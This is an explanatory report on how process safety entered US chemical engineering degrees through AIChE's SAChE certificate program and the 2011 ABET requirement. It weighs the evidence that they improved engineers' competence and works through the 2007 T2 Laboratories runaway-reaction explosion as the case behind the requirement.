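# Process safety in chemical engineering degrees: the SAChE program, the ABET requirement and their effect on engineers' competence

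## What process safety is and who decides what chemical engineers learn

Process safety is the prevention of major fires, explosions and toxic releases from industrial processes. In the United States, two measures have brought it into chemical engineering degrees. The Safety and Chemical Engineering Education program (SAChE) has supplied universities with teaching material since 1992. In 2011 ABET, the non-governmental body that accredits American engineering degrees, approved a change that made the hazards of chemical processes a compulsory part of accredited chemical engineering curricula. Both measures apply to teaching. It is much harder to determine whether they made engineers more competent, meaning better at recognizing and controlling hazards in their work.

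### Process safety and personal safety

A refinery with very few injuries can still be close to a disaster. Most injuries at work come from slips, falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Preventing them is called personal or occupational safety. In a bulletin for plant workers, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2008) used an analogy from the Australian professor Andrew Hopkins to explain how this differs from process safety. Airlines run programs to keep baggage handlers from straining their backs, but they don't expect those programs to make their aircraft less likely to crash.

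BP made roughly that mistake at its refinery in Texas City, Texas. On March 23, 2005, during the restart of a unit that processes hydrocarbons, a distillation tower flooded, the pressure rose too high and hydrocarbons shot out of a vent stack. The explosions killed fifteen workers and injured 180 other people, many of them in or around work trailers near the stack, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). The CSB is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine or regulate anyone. Contract workers had just returned to the trailers from a lunch in honor of an excellent record on personal injuries, according to *CSB*, an article on the agency's findings in the trade magazine EHS Today.

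An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that BP had significantly improved its personal safety but had then taken the falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, the journalist Uchenna Izundu reported in January 2007. The CSB's investigators similarly listed among the causes that BP's management measured and rewarded personal safety rather than process safety, according to the findings reproduced in *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019).

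In *Process vs Personal Safety*, the safety consultant Phil Eames gives six differences between process safety and personal safety, some of which bear directly on education. Anyone can see that a wet floor could cause a fall, but few people can look at a control valve and picture the chain of events that would follow its failure, so engineers need structured methods to find process hazards. The people whose actions lead to a process accident are also rarely its victims. They may sit in a distant control room or have modified the plant years before, and a general appeal to "be safe" has little effect on someone who is in no danger at the time. And because major process accidents are rare, most engineers never live through one and have to learn from other people's. Eames addresses companies, but his last point is also perhaps the best argument for teaching process safety at university, because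 engineers won't learn it from daily experience.

### Hazards, runaway reactions and HAZOP

A hazard is anything with the potential to do harm. A tank of flammable solvent is a hazard even if it never leaks. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. A reactive hazard is the potential of a chemical or mixture to react and release dangerous heat, pressure or toxic gas. Two liquids that are fairly harmless separately can pose a reactive hazard if somebody pumps them into the same vessel.

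The reactive hazard that matters most to the history of the ABET requirement is the runaway reaction, a reaction that produces heat faster than the equipment removes it and so keeps warming and speeding up. Suppose a reactor at 60°C is surrounded by cooling water at 20°C, and the reaction's heat output doubles with every 10 degrees of warming, a common rule of thumb. If the reactor warms to 90°C, heat output rises to eight times its earlier level. Heat removal depends on the temperature gap between reactor and coolant, which grows only from 40 degrees to 70, so cooling rises by 75 percent. From there the temperature climbs faster and faster until the reactants run out or the vessel bursts.

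Engineers look for such problems on paper with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team works through a plant's design and asks, for each pipe and vessel, what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value, for example if the cooling water stopped or liquid ran backwards through a pipe. For each departure, the team looks for possible causes, works out the consequences and checks whether anything in the design would prevent them.

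The method is simple to describe, but it depends on a team that can think of the causes. For *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education*, Ford, Dahm and colleagues (2025) surveyed chemical engineering departments at 95 institutions in the United States and Canada. One teacher told them that students asked about reverse flow in a pipe often cannot think of a single way it might happen. The fluid flow theory they have learned does not cover it.

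### The organizations

AIChE is the professional society of American chemical engineers. Hendershot recounts in *History of Process Safety and Loss Prevention* that it was running annual meetings on safety in ammonia plants as early as the 1950s. Its work on process safety took its present form after a toxic gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. AIChE responded by forming the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an alliance of companies that share what they know about preventing such accidents. SAChE was one of the center's early projects, so the companies that would later hire the graduates were involved in producing the teaching material from the start.

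Ford and colleagues give a timeline that begins with the Bhopal disaster in 1984. AIChE established CCPS in 1985. Daniel Crowl and Joseph Louvar published the first edition of their process safety textbook in 1990, when industry had many reference works but undergraduates had nothing suitable. CCPS formed SAChE in 1992. In 1997 ABET changed its criteria to give universities more freedom over their curricula. After an explosion at T2 Laboratories in 2007, the CSB recommended in 2009 that AIChE work with ABET to add reactive hazards to the undergraduate curriculum. ABET then changed its criteria in 2011.

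### How American accreditation works

No law obliges an American university to seek ABET's approval. ABET's *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual* (2026) describes accreditation in the United States as a "non-governmental, voluntary peer-review process", and ABET reviews a degree program only when the university asks in writing. Universities have good reason to ask, though, because many licensing and certifying bodies accept only graduates of accredited programs. ABET accredits individual degree programs, not whole departments or universities, and it does not grade the programs it accredits.

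Two sets of rules apply to chemical engineering degrees. The first, which every bachelor's program in engineering must satisfy, consists of eight general criteria covering students, educational objectives, student outcomes, continuous improvement, curriculum, faculty, facilities and institutional support. The curriculum criterion in ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) sets minimums, such as 30 semester credit hours of mathematics and basic science and 45 of engineering topics, and leaves the choice of courses to the university. Under the general criteria, graduates of every engineering discipline should be able to design with public health, safety and welfare in mind, but the criteria don't mention chemical reactions or plants.

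Program criteria add requirements for a single discipline, and those for chemical engineering include teaching the hazards of chemical processes. ABET limits program criteria to curriculum topics and faculty qualifications. A professional society can therefore use them to require that every student be taught a subject, but not to set an examination that every graduate must pass.

ABET is a federation of more than two dozen professional and technical societies. It assigns most disciplines a lead society, which drafts the program criteria, and for chemical engineering that society is AIChE. To change the criteria, AIChE submits a text and a rationale. A committee of ABET's engineering commission examines the proposal, the commission votes on it, and a delegation that oversees the engineering criteria gives final approval. If the change alters the meaning of a criterion, the public gets at least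 180 days to comment. In October 2025 the delegation released a revision of the chemical engineering criteria for public comment until June 2026, with a decision due that fall and first use in the 2027–28 reviews.

A review begins with a self-study report, in which the program explains how it meets each criterion. A team, usually made up of a chair and one program evaluator for each degree under review, then visits for about three days. The evaluators are volunteers from universities, industry, government and private practice. They interview teachers and students, look at graded student work and check for evidence that the curriculum covers the required topics. If the program fails to meet a criterion, the team reports a deficiency. If the program meets the criterion, but not strongly enough to protect the quality of the degree, the team reports a weakness, which the program must fix before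 the next review. The university can respond before the commission decides.

As the lead society, AIChE also maintains the list from which ABET typically draws evaluators. Chemical engineers both propose the rules for chemical engineering degrees and judge whether departments have followed them. This brings expertise to the evaluations, and it also means that evaluators belong to the same profession as the people whose programs they judge.

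Full accreditation reviews come at intervals of up to six years. A department reviewed just before a new criterion took effect could go most of that time before an evaluator asked about it, and its students would then need more years to graduate and find work. Any effect of a rule approved in 2011 would therefore have reached industry slowly and unevenly.

### Knowledge and competence

A curriculum can include a subject in one lecture or in a semester of design work. To describe the difference, teachers use Bloom levels, a ranking of depth of learning named after the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. It has six levels, which Ford and colleagues group into three pairs:

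- **Remember and understand.** A student can explain what a HAZOP is for.
- **Apply and analyze.** Given a drawing of a reactor, the student can work out what a loss of cooling would do.
- **Evaluate and create.** The student can spot what somebody else's HAZOP missed, or redesign the process so that the hazard disappears.

ABET sometimes specifies in its program criteria how deeply students must learn a subject. Architectural engineering students, for example, must reach the design level in one of four areas, the application level in another and the comprehension level in the remaining two. When a department reports a Bloom level in a survey, however, it is usually reporting the level its teachers expect, which students may not reach.

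Even a student who reaches the highest level has done so on paper. ABET's glossary defines competency as "knowledge, skill, or ability", which is broad enough to cover a good examination result. Competence in the stricter sense can be seen only at work, when an engineer notices that a planned change to a plant is dangerous and does something about it, perhaps despite a deadline or a skeptical manager. Some of the teachers who responded to Ford and colleagues doubted that a university could produce this. One wrote that students get some practice with HAZOP but lack the years in industry needed to understand cause and effect. Another thought that process safety is mostly about operating plants, which companies teach and universities do not. These are individual opinions rather than measurements, but the teachers had no obvious reason to talk down their own courses.

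### From a requirement to fewer accidents

A rule about university curricula can prevent accidents only if four things happen in sequence, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The requirement changes teaching | Accreditation documents and surveys of departments |
| Teaching changes what students know | Classroom studies and test results |
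| Knowledge changes conduct at work | Studies and surveys of working engineers |
| Conduct changes the number or severity of accidents | Accident records |

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. A department can add a lecture that students soon forget, and an engineer who remembers it may join a company that does not use that knowledge. At Texas City, for example, a well-taught engineer would still have worked for managers who rewarded low injury rates.

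The evidence has gaps at each stage. ABET keeps its correspondence with universities about reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot simply count how often evaluators have faulted a program for neglecting hazards, and they rely heavily on what departments say about themselves. Accident records cover the outcome that people care about, but Eames, writing about the measures that companies use, notes that process accidents are too infrequent for a count of them to show a meaningful trend. A whole country has more accidents to count, but its regulations, equipment and mix of industries also change over a decade or two, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a university course.

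An accident investigation does not fit neatly into any of the four rows, because it works back from a single disaster to what the people involved did not know. Investigators can make a strong case that knowledge was missing, but they can only guess whether a course taken years earlier would have supplied it and whether the engineer would have acted on it.

SAChE also influences teaching without any requirement. It had been offering material to universities for nineteen years when ABET approved its rule, so some departments may have taught process safety well before it was required, and the rule did not necessarily cause any rise in teaching after 2011.

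## The SAChE program and what its certificates show

### Teaching before SAChE

From 1965 to 1993, an AIChE committee surveyed chemical engineering departments about their courses but asked almost nothing about process safety. Ford and colleagues reviewed these surveys and found "plant safety" and "safe products" in one from 1972 on material balances, the course in which students learn to account for everything that enters and leaves a process. However, that survey's list of the criteria engineers use to make decisions did not include process safety. The closest topics in later surveys were "stability" in process control and environmental science as an elective, until 1990 and 1991, when respondents included safety among the topics they wanted textbooks to add for courses on material balances and reactor design.

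The survey had no questions about process safety, so some departments may well have taught it in those years without being counted. But the people who wrote the questions evidently did not regard the subject as a normal part of the degree, even several years after Bhopal.

Industry and CCPS gave professors the first help, inviting them from 1989 to workshops with plant tours, talks by industrial experts and sessions on how to teach process safety. In 1990 a CCPS committee published a book of safety-related homework problems for courses across the degree. It gave students the book for free and sent teachers a second book with the solutions. A thermodynamics professor could assign one of these problems without giving up a lecture. Crowl and Louvar's textbook, published the same year, suited a full course on process safety.

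### Small doses of safety

Accounts differ on when SAChE began. AIChE says the program was chartered in 1992. But Louvar, then a consultant to the program, dated the work to 1985 in *Safety and Chemical Engineering Education* (2008). So did Scott Berger, then the executive director of CCPS, in ISHN's *Chemical engineers institute ready to bolster reactive chemical safety education for students* (2009). The dates are compatible if CCPS began its work on education in 1985, the year it was founded, and turned that work into a formal program with member universities in 1992.

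The program started with 37 member universities and later had more than 100. It built up about 70 teaching modules, including case histories of accidents and reference material from industry. The modules were originally PowerPoint files and quizzes, according to AIChE's *SAChE Celebrates 30 Years of Advancing Safety Education* (2022), and students saw them only if an instructor chose to present them. The membership figures don't show how many students saw them.

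According to Louvar, the material was meant to make safety part of how students think by introducing it in small quantities throughout their education. He argued that they would then carry a "safety culture" into their jobs, which would motivate them to design, install and manage safe plants. He left the detailed teaching of process safety to industry, and expected company training to work much better for people who already had the right attitude.

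The theory doesn't require a new graduate to know how to size a relief valve. Its much more ambitious assumption is that a homework problem in one course and a video in another can change how students think, and that the change will last in a workplace where managers may reward something else, as they did at Texas City. Louvar measured neither the change nor whether it lasted. His evidence of progress was a list of activities: the workshops, the online materials, the certificates, and prizes of $200 to $600 for student designs that made the best use of safety principles.

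The theory also depends on professors, many of whom have never worked in a chemical plant. The workshops are meant to address this. In Louvar's time, about 25 professors a year attended one, paying only for their travel to and from the host plant. AIChE has kept that arrangement, and by January 2022 more than 700 faculty members had taken part. Anil Gokhale, senior director of CCPS, told AIChE that the workshops are meant to equip professors to teach the subject, not to give them advanced knowledge. Because many universities are reluctant to add courses to a full degree, professors learn how to work process safety into courses they already teach, such as fluid mechanics. The attendance figure does not show how many of them went on to do so.

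### From slides to online certificates

In 2007 SAChE began offering certificates directly to students, who could work through an online tutorial and take an online test without waiting for a professor to teach the subject. AIChE's *The Safety and Chemical Engineering Education (SAChE) Certificate Program* (2012) listed eight certificates, on subjects including runaway reactions, chemical reactivity hazards, dust explosions and risk assessment. The certificates were free for undergraduate members of AIChE, and undergraduate membership was also free. AIChE advertised the certificates as an advantage in a competitive job market.

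In 2009 the CSB recommended that AIChE tell all its student members about the certificates, but when AIChE overhauled the program in 2016, only a few hundred students a year were taking SAChE courses.

The overhaul followed complaints from industry members of the CCPS advisory board that newly hired engineers knew too little about process safety and that most professors lacked the industrial experience to teach it. AIChE's charitable foundation responded with the Undergraduate Process Safety Learning Initiative, with initial funding from the oil company Chevron. The initiative consists of interactive online courses that replace the old SAChE modules, the workshops for professors, and "bootcamps" for students.

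These complaints are limited evidence about SAChE's first two decades, because AIChE's account gives only the board members' impressions, without any test of the recruits. Louvar had assigned the detailed teaching to companies, and now companies were unhappy with how little their recruits knew. The small doses of teaching may not have worked, too few students may have received them, or the companies may have come to expect more. The tiny enrollment makes the second explanation plausible, at least for the certificates.

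The bootcamps come closest to the work of an engineer. They usually last two days, and instructors from industry set problems that require students to find the hazards in a process and decide how to reduce the risks. But the bootcamps are far smaller in scale than the online courses. AIChE had held 32 bootcamps for more than 1,000 students by January 2022. By then it had also awarded more than 216,000 certificates, and 765 universities were taking part in the certificate program.

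### The courses and who completes them

AIChE divides the courses into three levels. Its *Safety and Chemical Engineering Education (SAChE) Certificate Program* recommends the basic courses for students who have reached their second year and have not yet done an internship. The intermediate courses are for the final year, when students know enough chemical engineering to follow the technical material. The advanced courses cover particular topics and industries in more depth, and which ones a student needs depends on the career they plan to pursue.

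SAChE had 36 courses in 2022: 5 at Level 1, 11 at Level 2 and 20 at Level 3. Ford and colleagues obtained SAChE's figures on completions for that year. Dividing total completions by the number of courses gives the average per course.

| Courses | Number | Share of all completions in 2022 | Average share per course |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Level 1 | 5 | 36% | 7.2% |
| All of Level 2, plus two popular Level 3 courses | 13 | 45% | 3.5% |
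| The rest of Level 3 | 18 | 19% | 1.1% |

The two popular advanced courses were on inherently safer design, which means removing a hazard instead of guarding against it, and on layer of protection analysis, a method for judging whether a plant's separate safeguards are enough for a given risk. Students completed the average Level 1 course nearly seven times as often as the average advanced course outside these two. Part of the gap is intentional, since AIChE does not expect everyone to study dust explosions or the siting of plant buildings, but it still means that a large share of the certificates are for introductory material.

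AIChE's course *An Introduction to Process Safety* takes two and a half hours. Students learn to distinguish process safety from workplace safety, estimate the risk of a simple accident scenario and explain how layers of protection can interrupt it. All five Level 1 courses together take about eleven hours, so a student with a single certificate may have spent only an afternoon earning it. AIChE's *Level Two Intermediate Curriculum* lists 35 hours for the whole of Level 2. Finishing both levels would take roughly as much time as a student spends in the classroom for a university course that meets three hours a week for a semester.

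The catalog has changed a little since 2022. In 2025, AIChE's course list for the chemical company FMC had 39 SAChE courses, each lasting between one hour and four and a half hours. Three have titles that AIChE was already using in 2012. AIChE's guide for professors, which matches the courses to the subjects of a chemical engineering degree, lists 34. Some courses are also available in Spanish, Mandarin and Portuguese. Students still pay nothing, and professors can get free access by asking AIChE for a code.

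CCPS has also combined part of the catalog into a larger qualification. According to AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Fundamentals Certificate Program*, a candidate must complete 24 SAChE courses in five groups, which run from the basics through hazards and risk to the management of process safety. AIChE estimates that the courses take 48 hours. Students pay a $100 administration fee, and CCPS gives candidates credit for courses they have already taken. CCPS intends the certificate for students, people early in their careers and experienced engineers who are taking on process safety duties, and describes it as a start toward its professional certification.

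### One course from beginning to end

The intermediate course on chemical reactivity hazards takes two and a half hours. AIChE recommends it for upper-level undergraduates who have had some exposure to process safety. Its three units are the same as those in AIChE's 2016 outline of the course.

In the first unit, students study three major accidents that involved uncontrolled reactions, and learn to define a chemical reactivity hazard and recognize its types. In the second, they learn how uncontrolled reactions lead to accidents and in which places or situations to expect them.

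In the third unit, students use a compatibility matrix, a table with the same chemicals along the top and down the side. The cell where two chemicals meet shows what happens if they mix. The cell for bleach and acid, for example, would show that they produce toxic chlorine gas. Ten chemicals make 45 pairs, too many for most people to remember, so the table is useful in any plant where somebody might connect a hose to the wrong tank. Students then match hazards with the measures that contain or control them.

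Most of the course's objectives are at the lower Bloom levels, where students describe, define, recognize and identify. Using the matrix counts as application, but of a fairly simple kind. A matrix also doesn't show whether the cooling on a particular reactor is adequate when the chemicals are supposed to react. That requires data on how much heat the reaction gives off at each temperature and how fast the equipment can remove it. AIChE has a separate course on reactor runaway and overpressure protection, but it is at the advanced level, where most courses have low enrollment.

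The formal requirements for a certificate have been fairly strict. *Using the Sache Website to Enhance Undergraduate Safety Education* (2014), a paper for AIChE's annual meeting, describes a revision that split the certificates into segments of about an hour, each with its own quiz. Students then took a final exam that mixed questions they had already seen with new ones, and they needed 90 percent to pass. That pass mark predates the 2016 overhaul.

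Retakes make a high pass mark less demanding. On its help page for online courses, AIChE told students locked out after three failed attempts that they could take the test again by logging out, logging back in and declining to resume where they had left off. If attempts are independent, an unprepared student with a 30 percent chance of passing each one has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in five, and a higher chance if the questions repeat. Allowing retakes is sensible when the purpose is to get people to learn the material, because going back over mistakes is a good way to learn, but it makes the certificate less useful for telling strong students from weak ones.

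### What passing is evidence of

In 2012, AIChE claimed only that "successfully completing a module displays knowledge of the material presented." That seems about right. Somebody who has passed the reactivity course has very probably heard of reactive hazards, seen their effects in three real accidents and, at least once, chosen enough correct answers about them to pass. This is a real gain for a student whose professors never mention the subject.

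AIChE now promises more for Level 2 as a whole. Its learning outcomes include an understanding of basic principles "that enables their application in an industrial or commercial environment". An online test is poor evidence that a student can apply the principles at work. A student taking the course Chemical Reactivity Hazards knows before reading the first question that the answer will involve chemical reactivity. An engineer may simply be asked to increase output or replace a supplier. The hard part is noticing that the request involves a hazard at all, and a student can score 100 percent on the test without having to do this.

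Even a perfect score would not confirm Louvar's theory, because the tests measure what students know and he wanted them to care about safety. Knowing and caring probably go together to some extent, but a student who takes a course because a professor assigned it, or because it will look good on a résumé, can pass without caring much. To test the theory, researchers would have to follow students with different amounts of exposure to process safety into their jobs and compare how they behave.

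A simple comparison of engineers with and without certificates would be misleading, because students who take optional safety courses were probably more interested in safety to begin with. The same problem arises with departments. *Analysis of the Use of SAChE Modules in Undergraduate Programs* (2024) found that institutions that required SAChE modules more often expected a high level of comprehension from their students than those that did not. The modules may have raised those expectations, or departments that already took process safety seriously may have been quicker to require the modules.

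Some universities make the certificates part of a taught course. This is an appropriate use of them, because a teacher can then find out whether students can apply what they learned online. At the City College of New York, students must finish four Level 1 certificates before they start the process safety course, according to CCNY's *CHE 31400 Introduction to Process Safety*. During the course they use the Level 2 material alongside lectures, case studies and projects. The New Jersey Institute of Technology likewise combined SAChE courses with Crowl and Louvar's textbook in *CHE 312 Chemical Process Safety* (2025).

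### The goal of a certificate for every graduate

AIChE's *Undergraduate Process Safety Learning Initiative* states the ultimate goal that all graduates with a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering should be trained in process safety, "by passing the required SAChE certificates" and demonstrating "a certain level of training". It does not specify which certificates are required or what level is enough, so two people could disagree about whether the same graduating class had met the goal.

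The totals that AIChE published in 2022 don't show how many students earned certificates either, because they are counts of certificates and universities. With 216,000 certificates and 36 courses available, the number of students is somewhere between 6,000, if each completed every course, and 216,000, if each completed only one.

A rough calculation suggests that the goal was still far off at that point. If AIChE issued all 216,000 certificates in the six years from 2016 to 2021, which is a generous assumption, it issued an average of 36,000 a year worldwide. American universities alone awarded at least 8,697 bachelor's degrees in chemical engineering in 2022. Giving each of those graduates just the five Level 1 certificates would have taken about 43,500 certificates. The yearly number was probably rising, so the average likely understates the 2021 figure, but many of the certificates must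 have gone to students in other countries.

Other evidence supports this. According to a 2019 University of Michigan presentation, only 12 to 14 of the department's 120 to 130 final-year students took its safety course. The department noted that other universities used design assignments or SAChE certificates, but still estimated that 10 to 15 percent of a graduating class usually had satisfactory safety training. This is one department's estimate, based on its own judgment of what is satisfactory. But in 2023 more than a third of the departments that Ford and colleagues surveyed required no SAChE courses, so their students decided for themselves whether to earn any certificates.

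## The T2 Laboratories explosion as the case for a requirement

SAChE did not require professors to teach runaway reactions or students to learn about them. On December 19, 2007, an explosion at T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, killed four people and injured 32, prompting a push for a requirement. One of the dead was a co-owner with a degree in chemical engineering. The CSB concluded that the company had not recognized the hazard of its process, and it partly blamed what chemical engineers learn at university.

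### The company and its process

A chemical engineer and a chemist founded T2 in 1996 to blend solvents, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). Two years later a distributor asked them to manufacture MCMT, a manganese compound that raises the octane of gasoline. Neither owner had worked with reactive processes, and they took another two years to agree. The chemist worked out a recipe from old patents and ran about 110 test batches in a one-liter glass reactor. Money was short, so T2 bought a used 2,450-gallon steel reactor. It began full-scale production in January 2004. By late 2007 it had 12 employees and was making three batches a week.

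Each batch started with a liquid hydrocarbon called MCPD, blocks of sodium metal and a solvent called diglyme. Operators heated the mixture until the sodium melted and reacted with the MCPD, giving off hydrogen and heat. The hydrogen escaped through a one-inch pipe with a valve that kept the reactor at about 50 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The operators turned off the heating at about 300°F, and the heat from the reaction kept raising the temperature. At about 360°F, they began running city water into a jacket around the reactor, where it boiled and carried the heat away as steam.

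### Batch 175

At about 11:00 a.m. on December 19, the operator began heating T2's 175th batch. At 1:23 p.m. he had a colleague phone the owners, who were off site, to report a cooling problem. When they arrived, the chemist went to look for the mechanic, and the engineer went to the control room and then to the reactor. The engineer told one of the operators that he thought there would be a fire, waved employees away and returned to the control room, 50 feet from the reactor.

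The reactor burst at 1:33 p.m. with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed the engineer, the operator in the control room and two others who were leaving the area. Twenty-eight of the injured worked at neighboring businesses. The blast also destroyed a trucking company's office trailer, but the staff had gone home early for the holidays.

The CSB ruled out contamination, a wrong recipe and overheating by the hot oil system, which left insufficient cooling as the only credible cause. Survivors also remembered the operator reporting a cooling problem. The CSB never found out which part of the cooling system had failed. The jacket had one water supply and no backup ready for use, and T2 ran the cooling parts until they broke. A stuck valve, a blocked pipe or mineral scale could have disabled the cooling system. At the public meeting in Jacksonville transcribed in the U.S.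 Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories Explosion and Fire* (2009), a man in the audience pointed out that the local water is very hard.

### The second reaction

To see what an uncooled batch would do, the CSB had a laboratory repeat T2's recipe with about 50 grams of material. The intended reaction appeared at about 350°F. A second, much stronger reaction between the sodium and the solvent began above 390°F, within about 40 degrees of the temperature at which T2 ran every batch. In a sealed test cell, this second reaction heated the mixture by 2,340°F a minute, raised the pressure by about 32,000 psi a minute and burst the cell.

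Three chemical engineers built a mathematical model of the accident from these tests. Willey, Cutlip and Fogler (2011), in *Kinetic Modeling of the Reactions Involved in the T2 Explosion*, estimated the speed of both reactions from the CSB's temperature records and the pressure from the amount of gas produced. The central equation is simple:

rate of warming = (heat generated − heat removed) ÷ heat capacity of the contents

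The heat removed equals UA × (T − Tₐ), where T is the temperature of the mixture, Tₐ is the temperature of the water in the jacket and UA measures how easily heat passes between them. If the cooling fails completely, UA is zero and all the heat stays in the reactor. In *Safety Module 1*, Willey, Cutlip and Fogler (2021) ask students to run the model with UA set to zero, then find the smallest UA that would have kept the solvent from decomposing. They treat the second reaction as a breakdown of diglyme that sodium speeds up, whereas the CSB describes it as a reaction between diglyme and sodium, but the heat and hydrogen are equally dangerous in both cases.

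The University of Michigan's *Lecture 25*, which teaches a simplified version of the model, gives the heat of the first reaction as 45.4 kilojoules per mole and the second as 320 kilojoules per mole of diglyme. One of the CSB's test samples contained roughly 0.22 moles of sodium and 0.15 moles of diglyme, so the first reaction could release about 10 kilojoules and the second nearly 50.

Ten kilojoules would warm a sample of that size by roughly 100°C, or 180°F, assuming a typical heat capacity for organic liquids. The intended reaction could therefore heat an uncooled mixture from sodium's melting point, about 210°F, to around 390°F without outside heat, and in T2's reactor the hot oil had already supplied some heat. Without cooling, a normal batch had enough energy to set off the second reaction.

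### Why the rupture disk opened too late

The reactor's emergency vent was a four-inch pipe closed by a rupture disk, a thin plate that breaks at a chosen pressure. T2's disk broke at 400 psig, after the second reaction had taken over. That reaction raises the pressure by 32,000 psi a minute, or more than 500 psi every second. The CSB's investigators estimated that the reactor failed at about 5,000 psi, less than ten seconds after the vent opened. They concluded that a vent opening only at 400 psig would probably not have saved the reactor, whatever its size.

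A disk that broke at 75 psig would have opened during the first reaction. The drop in pressure would have lowered the boiling points of the MCPD and diglyme, and they would have started to boil. Boiling absorbs heat, and the escaping vapor would have carried away some of the reactants, so the mixture would probably never have reached the temperature at which the second reaction begins.

The CSB's tests give this explanation some support. In two runs with an open cell, which let vapor escape into a larger vessel, the pressure peaked below 100 psig. In two runs with the same recipe in a sealed cell, the pressure passed 1,500 psig and the cell burst. But the gas from the open cells had more room to expand, and those mixtures still got hotter than 650°F, so the case for 75 psig depends partly on calculation.

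The people who decided that the disk should open at 400 psig died in the explosion, so investigators had only secondhand accounts of their reasons. These suggested that T2 had considered the hydrogen produced in normal operation, the pressure the vessel could stand and the pressures it wanted in all three steps of the process. This approach was sensible if the only danger was too much hydrogen from a normal batch. In Northeastern University's *Teaching safety in the chem lab*, Willey concluded that a relief device should open slightly above the working pressure instead of close to the vessel's limit. T2 might have needed to change more than the disk to follow that advice, because the last step of its process also ran under pressure.

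### From a flask to a reactor

The chemist's 110 test batches gave no warning, mainly because a small vessel cools more easily than a large one. A reaction produces heat throughout the liquid, but the heat can leave only through the surface. If a vessel becomes *k* times as wide and tall, its surface grows by a factor of *k*² and its volume by *k*³, so each liter has only 1/*k* as much surface to cool it.

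T2's reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,270 liters. The cube root of 9,270 is about 21, so the reactor had roughly one twenty-first as much cooling surface per liter as a one-liter flask of the same shape. If the flask sheds all the heat of the reaction when it is 5°C warmer than its surroundings, the reactor would have to be about 105°C warmer than its surroundings to do the same, assuming heat crosses each square inch equally easily in both.

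The factor of 21 is only a guide, because the real vessels differed in shape and boiling water cools a wall much better than air does, but it fits what happened. The chemist sometimes had to heat his flask and never had to cool it. He also said that his tests never went above 380°F, which is 10°F below the temperature at which the second reaction starts. The first full-scale batch then produced unexpected heat, and T2 had to add cooling to a step that had needed none in the laboratory.

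Companies can test for this without risking a full-scale reactor. The CSB used test cells that lose very little heat through their walls, so a small sample behaves more like several tons would.

### The CSB's argument, premise by premise

The CSB named one root cause, T2's failure to recognize the runaway hazard. From this finding, it argued in three premises for a recommendation about universities.

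1. One of T2's owners had a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering.
2. Chemical engineering degrees seldom taught students about reactive hazards.
3. He did not recognize the reactive hazard of his own process.
4. Degrees should therefore teach students to recognize reactive hazards.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The owner even sat on the board that advised his university on its chemical engineering curriculum.

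For the second, the CSB relied on a 2006 survey in which 11 percent of departments required process safety, and on a look at some curricula. The owner had graduated at least a decade before the survey, when the subject was probably even rarer. The report doesn't review the courses he took, but Robert Hall, who led the investigation, said at the CSB's public meeting that neither owner had learned about reactive hazards in his education.

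The best evidence for the third premise is that the owner, in his last ten minutes, went back to a room 50 feet from the reactor. It's hard to believe he would have done so if he had expected it to explode. T2 employed three other chemical engineers to run the process, and according to the CSB, none of the employees realized that a catastrophic explosion was possible. A shared gap in training is a more natural explanation for four engineers missing the danger than one man's carelessness, although the other three may just have trusted their boss.

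The conclusion also depends on the premise that a course would have changed what the owner did. The report gives no separate argument for this premise, and some of its findings count against it.

### What T2 had already seen

Three of T2's first ten batches (1, 5 and 10) overheated unexpectedly. After Batch 1, the company added cooling to the first step. The CSB described Batch 5 as an uncontrolled, runaway reaction. So by the spring of 2004 the owner had watched his own reactor run away, which is surely more memorable than hearing about runaway reactions in a lecture. But T2 kept adjusting the recipe and running batches, and after Batch 11 the owner wrote to investors that the plant had started up successfully.

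At the public meeting, Hall compared this with the Challenger disaster. NASA had kept launching space shuttles with failing seals because every earlier flight had come back. The comparison is a good one, but it weakens the case for blaming education, because NASA had plenty of highly trained engineers.

Other findings suggest that T2 lacked more than knowledge. One of its design consultants identified the need for a HAZOP, but the CSB found no evidence that T2 ever did one. In July 2005, with Batch 42, the company raised the batch size by a third without any documented analysis, although a bigger batch can produce more heat and gas. Somebody at T2 must once have regarded a loss of cooling as an emergency, because an earlier version of the operating procedures told operators what to do if the cooling failed. The version in use in 2007 had no such instructions.

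In the owners' partial defense, they apparently knew only about the first reaction. Cooling had brought every overheated batch back under control, which would have encouraged them to think it always would. Nothing in their experience suggested that a batch would behave differently at 390°F than at 370°F.

A general course could have taught them to ask what else their chemicals might do if the reactor got hotter than planned, and to pay for a test, though it would not have taught them that sodium and diglyme react violently. About six American laboratories offered such tests commercially. The CSB spent about $125,000 on its own testing, a daunting sum for a company that was buying secondhand equipment.

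A much cheaper clue was also available in a 1960 patent that the CSB lists among those behind T2's process. The CSB cites the patent, which suggests that sodium and diglyme react at temperatures slightly above T2's normal one. The chemist was reading patents to find a recipe, but someone trained in reactive hazards might have seen this one as a warning.

Hall gave another reason to think that ignorance was the main problem. He said T2 spent money on protection against the hazards it knew about. This is perhaps the most useful evidence that the owners would have acted if they had known of the danger. Hall's claim fits poorly with the neglected cooling system, unless the owners didn't realize how much depended on it.

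### Why the CSB turned to universities

Regulation was the obvious alternative to a degree requirement, but the federal process safety standard did not cover T2's process. The standard, set by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires companies to analyze hazards, keep written procedures and review changes to their processes. T2 had neglected most of this. But the standard applies only to certain listed chemicals and to large quantities of flammable liquids and gases. T2 used none of the listed chemicals, and OSHA's tests after the accident found that the mixture from the first step of the process did not meet the legal definition of a flammable liquid.

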